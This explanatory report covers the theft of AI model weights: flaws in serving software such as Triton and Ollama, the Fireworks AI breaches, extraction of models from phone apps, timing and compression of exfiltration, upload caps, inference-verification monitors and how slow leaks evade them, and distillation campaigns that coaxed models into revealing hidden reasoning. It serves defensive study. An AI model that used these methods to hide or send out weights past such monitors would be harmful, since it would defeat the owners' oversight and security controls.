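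In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, leaving the trade-secret convictions in place. He did so because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

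On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

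## Theft from serving systems and from devices

Five of the eleven copies of the hospital's chest classifier are on the machines that use it, two on the hospital server and three on the X-ray machines. The other six are on training machines, in backups and in registries. An owner can take an old checkpoint offline, but a model in use has to stay where the software can read it. A copy on a device may also leave the owner's building.

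### Readable weights in memory

Encrypting a model file protects it only until someone runs the model. Ordinary serving software cannot use encrypted weights, so when the hospital server starts, it decrypts the classifier with a key and loads the weights into memory. They stay there while the server runs, because reloading them for every X-ray would waste time. An intruder with full control of the server can copy the weights from memory or use the key to decrypt the file on the disk. Some newer chips also encrypt the memory, a technique called confidential computing, which makes copying the weights much harder.

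The radiographers who use the classifier can't do any of this, because they have only query access. But that limit holds only if the serving software works properly and outsiders stay out of the accounts that manage it.

At a company that runs models for others, staff and automated jobs need access to many customers' models to keep the service running, so one stolen credential may expose the weights of several customers' models at once.

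### Flaws in serving software

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is an open-source program that serves models built with any of the major software libraries. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws that researchers at Wiz found in it in 2025. Used together, they could let an outsider without an account take over the server. Triton's component for Python models exchanges data with its helper programs through a region of memory whose name should stay secret, but a very large request could trigger an error message that included the name. Triton also lets users pass data through shared memory, and it didn't check that the region a user named belonged to that user. An outsider with the leaked name could therefore read and change Triton's private memory, and from there gain control of the server. Wiz did not publish the details of that last step.

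A thief who controlled the server would normally be able to copy the models, since Triton has to read their files to load them. Wiz lists model theft as a possible result, along with intercepting users' data and changing the answers they get. In a hospital, an attacker could intercept patients' scans and change the model's findings. Owners who served no Python models might still have been exposed, because other parts of Triton use the Python component internally.

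Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix 81 days later, on 4 August. The same advisory covered fixes for more than a dozen flaws in Triton, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*. Wiz does not describe any theft that used the three flaws it reported. Servers remain vulnerable until their owners install the fix.

A flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, exposed a different part of memory. *Bleeding Llama*, published in May 2026 by the data-security company Cyera, describes how an outsider could upload a model file labelled as containing more data than it did. Ollama then read past the end of the file into neighbouring memory and saved what it found as part of a new model, which the attacker could make Ollama send to their own server. The leaked data could include users' messages,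 system prompts and access keys. Cyera does not list other models' weights among these, but a leaked key might give access to a store of weights.

Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers on the open internet. Ollama does not require a login by default, which may matter more for model theft than the memory leak. The last step of the attack uses Ollama's normal function for sending a model to another server, which works without a login. A stranger could presumably use that function to send out an intact model, even from a server with the memory flaw fixed.

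Many of these 300,000 servers probably run open-weight models that anyone can download, so the figure is not a count of models at risk. A hospital that had fine-tuned such a model on its own patients' letters would be an exception. Cyera recommends blocking outside connections and putting a login in front of every Ollama server.

### The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models for businesses and lets customers train their own versions. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that intruders were misusing its internal credentials to gain access. The company has not said how the credentials were first compromised.

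David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, summarises the company's two bulletins. According to the first, the intruder reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customer accounts. These settings included access keys that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or the requests they sent to models. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, dates this bulletin to 9 October, three days after the discovery.

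The second intrusion came through a supplier, an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Attackers hit the provider on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach those machines and "run an unauthorized workload", according to the company update that Greig quotes. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customers' data. Fireworks detected this intrusion on the day it happened, and 杨 reports that the company has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

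According to the update of 9 November, investigators Fireworks had hired from Unit 42, the security team at Palo Alto Networks, found that the intruder had also reached datasets and "incomplete" model weights in a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal attributes this finding to the investigation of the early-October breach, in which Fireworks had at first seen no evidence of access to models. The first bulletin may have been accurate when Fireworks published it, but "no evidence" is weak reassurance three days into an investigation, and a customer who relied on it would have waited a month to learn more.

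It is unclear what "incomplete" means here. Two Chinese-language reports translate it differently, with 杨 describing the weights as unfinished and 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, describing them as not whole. Unfinished weights could be checkpoints from a training run still in progress, and a late checkpoint can work almost as well as the final model. If the intruder instead got part of a finished file, the missing layers could make it nearly useless. The word might also refer to adapters without their base models, but a thief could probably download the base models, since Fireworks mainly serves open models.

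It is also unknown whose weights they were, how many models they came from, and whether the intruders copied them or only had access to them. Fireworks has confirmed unauthorised access to partial weights. If working weights left the company, this would be a confirmed theft of the kind that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had not found by December 2025. The intruders may not have been looking for weights, since Fireworks links them to a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models.

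Fireworks says its serving system keeps no prompts or answers by default, and it found no sign that any had leaked, according to 杨. This policy cannot protect weights, because the serving system must keep them to handle the next request. It also doesn't cover data that customers store for other jobs. The software company Notion had used Fireworks to sort conversations between its users and its AI assistant, and the exposed data included transcripts of some of them.

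Such findings can emerge slowly, as Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) suggests. Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November about a small dataset, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. On 6 November it warned that customers' data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed which dataset that was. The breach affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Fireworks is still investigating, and since the account of a single customer's data changed twice in a week, the account of the weights could change too.

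The stolen credentials also gave access to storage belonging to Fireworks' customers. Uber had set up a cloud storage area for Fireworks, and on 7 October, a day after Fireworks began containing the breach, an intruder used valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there. David notes that Uber's alerts never went off. Uber cut the connection on 9 October, when Fireworks notified it. A former driver has since sued Fireworks, alleging that it failed to use suitable safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026).

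Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, and as a result Cursor's marketplace distributed a tampered extension for about eleven hours on 29 October. David cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion, though each company traces its own to Fireworks.

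A hospital could lose models in the same way. Suppose it hires a company to serve the chest classifier and gives the company a key to its model store so the company can fetch each new version. If the key opens the whole store, a thief who steals it from the company could download models the company never served. David advises customers to limit what each key can reach and which networks it works from, and to practise cutting a supplier off quickly.

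Fireworks replaced the affected credentials and removed unnecessary permissions. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some services, and moved part of its training work to an isolated environment.

### Extraction from phone apps

On a phone, the thief may be the device's owner. An app that runs its model offline must include the model or download it later, and anyone can install the app on a phone they control and study it for as long as they like.

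*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) checked how well apps protected their models. Among 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, it found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. In 602 of these (41%), the model was unencrypted, so anyone could copy it out of the installation package. The study identified encrypted files by how random their contents looked. It did not count obfuscation, such as scrambled labels inside a model, as protection, because a thief can run a model without understanding it.

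For the encrypted models, Sun and colleagues ran the apps on their own phones and searched the memory for the decrypted weights. They report that this worked for 66% of the protected apps, though that figure probably covers only the apps they ran. They also report that the 18 different models they extracted appear in 347 apps, or 43% of all the apps with protected models. Both figures likely understate what a skilled thief could do, because the researchers deliberately used simple methods. Some developers had encrypted their models several times, and the researchers still found them decrypted in memory.

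Developers often license a model from a specialist company instead of training their own, so a few models can appear in many apps. Extracting one model can therefore expose a product that many developers pay for. Most of the extracted models recognised faces, checked that a live person was in front of the camera, or read identity and bank cards. None of these uses is medical, but a medical app that stores its model on the phone also has to decrypt it in memory.

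Since then, researchers have automated more of the work. *DeMistify*, a tool that extracts models from apps, ran 82.73% of them, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025). This suggests that extracted models are usually usable, though the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 66%, which measures how often researchers could get past encryption. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes hidden marks for identifying stolen copies, explains that such a tool also extracts the parts of the app that the model depends on. A thief then gets the steps that prepare each input as well as the weights.

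Developers can also compile a model into program code, so that the app contains no separate model file to copy. *NeuroDeX* is part of a line of research on recovering models from compiled programs. Compiling therefore makes theft slower and harder, but not impossible.

Phones can now hold much larger models than in 2020. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) covers language models that support mental health care decisions and run on the phone, so patients' words never have to leave it. A three-billion-parameter model needs about 1.5 to 2 GB of memory at four bits per parameter, which modern phones can provide. This design protects the patient's data from a breach at a company like Fireworks, but it puts a full copy of the weights on every user's phone.

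A phone can run a model that is larger than its working memory. Krause (2026), in *Millie 2*, ran a language model with 177 billion parameters on a phone with 12 GB of memory. The software predicts which parts of the model it will need next and loads them from storage while it is still computing with earlier parts. Krause published the weights, but a company could use the same method for a confidential model. Copying the phone's working memory once would then capture only some of the weights. The complete set would still be in storage, and the phone would need a way to decrypt it.

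### Scanners and hospital workstations

Medical devices have the same weakness, but fewer people have access to them. GE HealthCare's tube-finding algorithm can run on the mobile X-ray machine itself, so the machine has to store the weights in a usable form. A radiographer normally sees only the result on the screen, but someone with administrator rights could probably reach the files. That person might be a service technician, a member of the hospital's IT staff or an intruder who got in through the hospital's network.

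Manufacturers know which hospitals have bought their machines and can hold them to a contract, which they cannot easily do with everyone who downloads an app. This may discourage a hospital from copying a model, but it does not stop an intruder, who could steal a model installed in hundreds of hospitals from the one with the weakest security. Software fixes can also take longer to reach medical devices, because a hospital often has to wait for the manufacturer to test and release an update. If a scanner used serving software with a flaw like Triton's, the scanner could remain vulnerable for some time after the software's developer had fixed the flaw.

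A researcher may install a model on an ordinary workstation to try it out. The model file then has only the protection that the computer has. If several people share an administrator password, any of them can copy the model, and the log may show only the shared account.

A hospital can reduce the number of copies by keeping the model on one server and having the X-ray machines send their images there. GE's algorithm can also run this way. The hospital with three X-ray machines would then have one installation to guard instead of three. It would also have less to erase when it replaced the machines. If it sold a machine with the classifier still on its disk, the buyer would get a copy that the hospital could no longer delete. However, machines that rely on a server need a working connection to get a result, which can be a drawback for equipment that staff wheel from bed to bed.

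## Moving the weights out, and how the transfer is noticed

Most thieves, unlike the buyer of a used X-ray machine, have to send the files out over their victim's network, and the owner can stop the theft only while the transfer is running. The transfer can take hours or even months for a very large model, but it takes almost no time for the classifier.

### How long a transfer takes

The transfer time is the number of bits to send divided by the effective speed:

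T = N × b / (c × R)

N is the number of parameters, and b is the number of bits used to store each one. R is the rate at which the thief can send data, in bits per second. The compression ratio, c, is the file's original size divided by its compressed size, so c is 1 without compression.

A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2.6, stored at 8 bits per parameter, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending it uncompressed at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The classifier has 25 million parameters at 32 bits each, or 800 million bits, which take 0.8 seconds to send at the same speed.

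| Rate | Trillion-parameter model | Chest classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 8 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 minutes |

Stealing the classifier would take 93 days only if the hospital limited the connection to 100 bits per second, or about a dozen letters of plain text per second.

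A thief rarely gets the full speed of a connection, because other traffic shares it and a sudden large transfer is easy to spot. The formula also covers only network transfers, and an employee who can plug a portable drive into a machine with access to the weights could carry 2 TB out in a pocket.

### Limits on outgoing data

An owner can reduce R by capping how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, proposed this because weights are much larger than emails, source code and most other secrets. Even an intruder with full control of a server can't exceed the cap, provided it is enforced somewhere they can't reach.

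In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put preliminary limits on the rate at which data can leave its systems. It can block traffic when unusual network use suggests that someone is moving weights out. The company expects the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would struggle to get a model out before someone noticed, but it did not publish the current rates. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which made it better at detecting other problems.

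The cap on outgoing data can't be lower than what customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 post by one of the researchers working on these defences, roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. A cap set at normal traffic would therefore delay a thief by only about a day. One reader objected that the thief would have to block every customer's reply for that day, which somebody would surely notice. That seems right, so a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity that the owner left for busy periods. One day is the worst case, in which the thief doesn't care about being noticed.

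Operators can tighten the cap by compressing replies before they leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the paper behind the post, does this with language models, because a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. With adapters trained for particular subjects, the method shrank real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. A cap ten times tighter would make a one-day transfer take ten days. The researchers also had a large model help a smaller one by answering ten yes-or-no questions, which takes only ten bits. This fixed between 7% and 72% of the smaller model's failures, depending on the test, so it isn't ready for customers.

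None of this helps much with small models. The post gives the example of a team of about 20 people who run a public model with a private adapter of 10 to 200 MB. Their normal use produces around 0.7 GB of outgoing data a day, and a thief could copy the adapter out in between 20 minutes and 8 hours without exceeding that rate. The chest classifier is in the same size range.

A cap on outgoing data would work better for a hospital whose server returned only a 1 KB result for each of 500 X-rays a day. A cap at that level would stretch the theft of the classifier to 200 days. But many systems also send back a marked-up image. At 10 MB per image, the daily traffic would be 5 GB, and a cap that allowed this much would let a thief copy the classifier out in about half an hour. The cap also wouldn't protect the copies on the X-ray machines or in the backups. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft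 of a very large model, but they offer little protection for a clinical one.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

A thief can also make c in the formula larger by compressing the weights more than a company serving the model would. The company needs the compressed model to run quickly and give good answers, which has usually limited compression to a quarter of the 16-bit size at best. The thief can accept slow unpacking because it happens only once, and can then repair the damage from compression with further training.

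In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then unpacked it and trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train it originally. It then scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

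The evidence is weaker for larger models. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although the researchers gave it much less repair training, and more training might have closed some of the gap. Their upper figure of 100-fold compression relies on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed surprisingly little when they compressed it 160-fold, but they did not fully test that model's abilities afterwards.

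To turn these ratios into transfer times, Brown and colleagues imagined the theft of a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The thief has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but has no physical access. The owner inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief must disguise the data as normal replies to up to 200,000 fake or hijacked accounts. The study assumes that at most a tenth of each reply can carry stolen data. Its assumptions give these times at the upper limits:

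| What the average user receives | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The second row matches the study's main claim that compression can cut the time a theft takes from months to days. The type of output matters even more than compression, because a service that sends video has far more outgoing traffic in which to hide the weights than one that sends text.

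These times assume a compression ratio of 32, or half a bit per parameter. The closest level the researchers tested, 0.58 bits, lowered the smaller model's score to 48.4%, so the thief would get a noticeably worse model. At a ratio of 16, the transfer times for compressed weights double. Both ratios assume 16-bit weights, but many developers now store weights in far fewer bits. Kimi K3 already uses about four and a half bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would make it only about four times smaller.

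The study also assumes a 0.1% chance per day that the owner detects the theft. With text and images, the thief then succeeds 89% of the time without compression and 99.6% of the time with it. If the daily chance of detection were 2%, those figures would be 9% and 93%. Compression therefore helps a thief most when the owner is watching fairly well. The calculation doesn't account for detection becoming more likely as the thief sends more data, or for someone noticing the heavy computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines.

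A thief who compresses the weights largely cancels the protection an operator gains by compressing its replies. With a cap of 1 TB a day, stealing the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes one day in the worst case. Compressing the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter cuts that to about three and a half hours. If the operator then compresses its replies tenfold and lowers the cap to match, the theft takes about a day and a half.

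Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. One trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% more costly to compress. Another rearranged the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

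They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a particular copy was made. The mark could show which data centre a stolen copy came from, though it does not prevent theft. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it in full after 1.2 million tokens of further training. That is far less than the billion tokens needed to repair the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

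### Checking a server's replies

To detect weights being sent out disguised as replies, the owner can check whether the model should have given those replies. A chatbot picks each token partly at random, but its random numbers are determined by a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same model and seed should therefore make almost exactly the same choices, with small differences because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next.

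Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a way to tell these harmless differences from suspicious ones. They tested it on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief avoiding detection could send out less than 0.5% of the data that could leave an unchecked server. That slows a theft at least 200-fold, so a 1 TB model that could otherwise be stolen in a day would take more than 200 days. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on what could get past the check, so it is stronger evidence than a count of simulated thefts caught.

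Checking the replies takes much less computation than producing them. The trusted server already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one at a time, which uses the chips three to five times more efficiently. It also needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of replies carry stolen data, checking 460 replies gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however many replies the service sends. Rinberg and colleagues calculated these savings but did not measure them on a commercial service.

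False alarms are the harder problem. The paper gives the per-token false alarm rate as below 1% in its summary and as 0.01% in its list of results. Even at 0.01%, about one in twenty innocent replies of 500 tokens would contain a false alarm. The paper lets each company decide how to combine the results from many tokens.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) showed how much that decision matters. They built a simple alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method rated as dangerous. Over 250 replies, it went off for at least 98% of innocent streams on every model, and it completely missed the simpler of two simulated thefts. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is also an author of the 2025 paper being criticized.

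Their replacement adds up weak evidence across whole replies and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It raised none in the tests and caught every simulated case of the simpler theft, typically within 6 to 14 replies. It did worse against a thief who knew the server's seed and leaked data very slowly. On two of the four models, it missed nearly all of these thefts at every speed tested. The 1% guarantee holds only while the service's software and its users' requests stay similar to those used to set up the alarm, so the owner has to recalibrate it after a change.

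The thefts it missed were extremely slow, leaking up to about 0.05 bits per token. Even at that rate, stealing an uncompressed trillion-parameter model would take around 160 trillion tokens of replies. Stealing a 256-bit access key would take only about 5,000, so a leak too slow for stealing the model directly could still be used to steal a key to another copy.

The approach depends on the intruder being unable to control the checking server or the logs, or to predict which replies the owner will check. It covers only data that leaves in replies, so it would miss a thief who copied a backup. The hospital has little need for it because its classifier returns one rounded probability per X-ray, which leaves almost no room for hidden data.

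### Signals in the logs

Most thieves probably won't use disguised replies if they can download the file. Registries, storage services and networks can log such downloads. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for three signs of theft.

One sign of theft is a download from the registry that is much larger than a routine request for a model's description. Download size can distinguish copying weights from browsing, but it can't distinguish a thief from a server that needs the model. Alerts based on size therefore give false alarms whenever a team releases a new version, restarts a group of servers or moves to a new storage provider. At a registry with 2,000 large downloads a day, a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 20 false alarms daily, and staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

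Zhang and colleagues also suggest watching for odd version promotions, where someone moves an experimental model into production without the usual steps. An intruder might do this to put a tampered model into use, or to move a model somewhere it is easier to copy. The usual innocent explanation is an emergency. If a new version of the classifier starts missing collapsed lungs on a Sunday, the on-call engineer may restore an older one by hand and do the paperwork on Monday. A thief who only wants a copy may never promote anything, so a lack of odd promotions is weak evidence that no theft occurred.

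The last sign is a jump in outgoing traffic soon after someone uses a privileged account to open model files or logs. Together, these events are stronger evidence of theft than either alone, since administrators routinely open files and networks are often busy. This check still gives false alarms when an administrator backs up files to the cloud or sends a large dataset to a research partner. It also misses slow thefts, such as that of Linwei Ding, who spread his uploads over a year, and thefts of files as small as the classifier.

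Someone also has to act on the alerts. Zhang and colleagues recommend ranking them by severity and reconstructing the chain of events behind each one, a step that came too late at Hugging Face in July 2026.

For a small model, a download's destination is a better sign of theft than its size. The approved classifier should go from the registry only to the hospital's server and its three X-ray machines, so a download by any other machine should prompt a phone call, even if it takes less than a second. This rule would give a false alarm if the hospital replaced an X-ray machine without updating the list of approved machines, but that happens rarely enough for someone to check every case. It would not catch an intruder who had taken over one of the four approved machines and copied the file from there.

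## Copying a model by querying it

Someone with only query access can copy the chest classifier without touching its files, so an alert on unusual downloads can't catch them. They send in X-rays, record the probability returned for each one, and train their own model to give the same answers. Researchers call this model extraction and the copy a substitute model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that the copier can reduce the number of queries by using earlier answers to choose more informative inputs.

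"Copying" a model can mean quite different things. Exact recovery gives the copier the original's weights, or a set that behaves identically. Matching the original's behaviour on only one task, such as diagnosing pneumonia, produces a different network that usually gives the same answers on that task. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also pass on general abilities such as writing code. In that case, the copier normally starts with a capable model of their own.

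### Solving for the weights

Exact recovery is easiest for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a fixed number called the bias. With d inputs, the output is:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker must find d weights and one bias, and each query gives one equation. So d + 1 queries are enough, provided none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a linear risk score has two inputs. The query (0, 0) returns 3, so the bias is 3. The query (1, 0) returns 5, so the first weight is 2. The query (0, 1) returns 2, so the second weight is −1. The copier now has the whole model and can work out that (4, 3) gives 8 without another query. The same method works for logistic regression, which many clinical risk scores use, because converting the probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)) produces a linear formula. If the service rounds its answers to whole percentages,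 the copier needs more queries and gets only close estimates.

The chest classifier has about 25 million parameters, so by the same counting a copier would need roughly 25 million answers. Collecting them would take 137 years at the hospital's 500 X-rays a day. The equations are also much harder to solve. Networks like ResNet-50 contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative, so the formula linking the X-ray to the answer changes each time a unit switches on or off. The copier has to find these switching points by querying the model. More than one set of weights also fits the answers, since swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights file but none of the outputs.

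Small networks are still vulnerable. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about 3 million queries to recover a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters. Their copy matched the original almost perfectly, but the attack required very precise outputs. The classifier is also about 250 times larger than the network they copied.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two commercial models, OpenAI's Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. This layer takes the network's internal summary of the text, a list of h numbers, and turns it into a score for every token the model could produce next. Because the layer is linear, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h patterns. The researchers collected more than h lists and found 1,024 independent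 patterns for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The patterns also gave them the layer's weights, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They did not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs in response, and OpenAI has since retired both models.

### Copying a medical model's answers

A thief who wants a working classifier can use a substitute with high fidelity instead of the original weights. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the substitute agrees with the original, so it differs from accuracy. If the hospital's classifier is right about 90 of 100 X-rays on a yes-or-no question and the substitute agrees with it on 95, the substitute could be right about anywhere from 85 to 95.

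Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tested this kind of copying on classifiers for gallbladder cancer and COVID-19. Their attacker had a limited number of queries and none of the original training data, yet could copy the classifiers effectively by querying them with publicly available images. They improved the copy by also training it on images they had never sent to the original, which used no queries.

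Some medical models write a report on a scan instead of returning a probability, so each query gives an attacker much more to learn from. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, copied a report generator without any medical images by sending it ordinary photographs with carefully calculated noise added. A hospital therefore can't count on the scarcity of X-rays to prevent copying.

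Chest X-rays aren't very scarce. The US National Institutes of Health has released more than 112,000 of them, with labels that software extracted from the written reports, sometimes incorrectly. A thief could query the hospital's classifier with the same images to get labels closer to the judgement of the hospital's experts.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on the model, and Zhao and colleagues note that current theory can't put firm limits on it. If it takes 10,000, a thief using a radiographer's account could send 50 extra X-rays a day and finish in 200 days, raising the hospital's traffic by only 10%. A cloud service with thousands of customers might receive the same 10,000 queries in an afternoon without anyone noticing.

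### Distilling a general-purpose model

A chatbot's replies can be used directly as training examples, so a company can collect millions of questions and replies and fine-tune its own model on them. Replies that include the model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how to reach an answer. For that reason, some developers hide the reasoning from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that got models to reveal this hidden reasoning without breaking into any database.

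Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic's later figures are higher. According to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), Anthropic said in its September threat report that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts for more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. That averages about 46 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Anthropic also counted more than 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

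The same report accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding Kimi customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as Kimi's. If that is right, patients' letters that a hospital sent to Kimi could have reached another company without the hospital's knowledge. These claims come from a competitor of Moonshot, and forwarding a request doesn't by itself show that Moonshot trained on the reply.

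### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a cybersecurity advisory on Chinese companies distilling American models. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
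|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Used 18 listed models, including Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve coding, customer-service dialogue and other skills |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini to improve M2, and tried to make Claude Code believe it was a MiniMax product |
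| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, as well as data from Claude Opus |

The agencies allege that the companies avoided detection by spreading requests over cloud providers and resellers. The companies also used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. When a provider blocked one route, their systems automatically switched to another. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

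For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the targeted models and skills but give no logs, account numbers or examples of copied text. The period given for DeepSeek ends in mid-2025, but the list of models it supposedly used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year. R1 first appeared in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models, though DeepSeek kept updating V3 through 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may build on. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, and these mistakes don't disprove the main allegation, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

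The most ambitious claim is that distillation forms "the core" of the companies' development. An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that this doesn't match the public evidence, which shows companies finding ways to train good models with fewer chips. The volume of data partly supports him. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 23 billion, or about 0.15% of the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot reported using to train Kimi K2. Even exchanges ten times as long would make up about 1.5%. But a small amount of good data used late in training can greatly improve coding or reasoning, so distillation could matter much more than its share of the data suggests.

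DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). China's foreign ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used around the world and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

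In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made an earlier version of the accusation, saying that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The short gap is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs alone. It is a weaker argument against the agencies' claim that Fable's outputs were among the training data, since two weeks could be long enough for a last round of fine-tuning. Outside researchers also complained in July about the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

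OpenAI's later accusation has a similar weakness. The company linked part of the July operation to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

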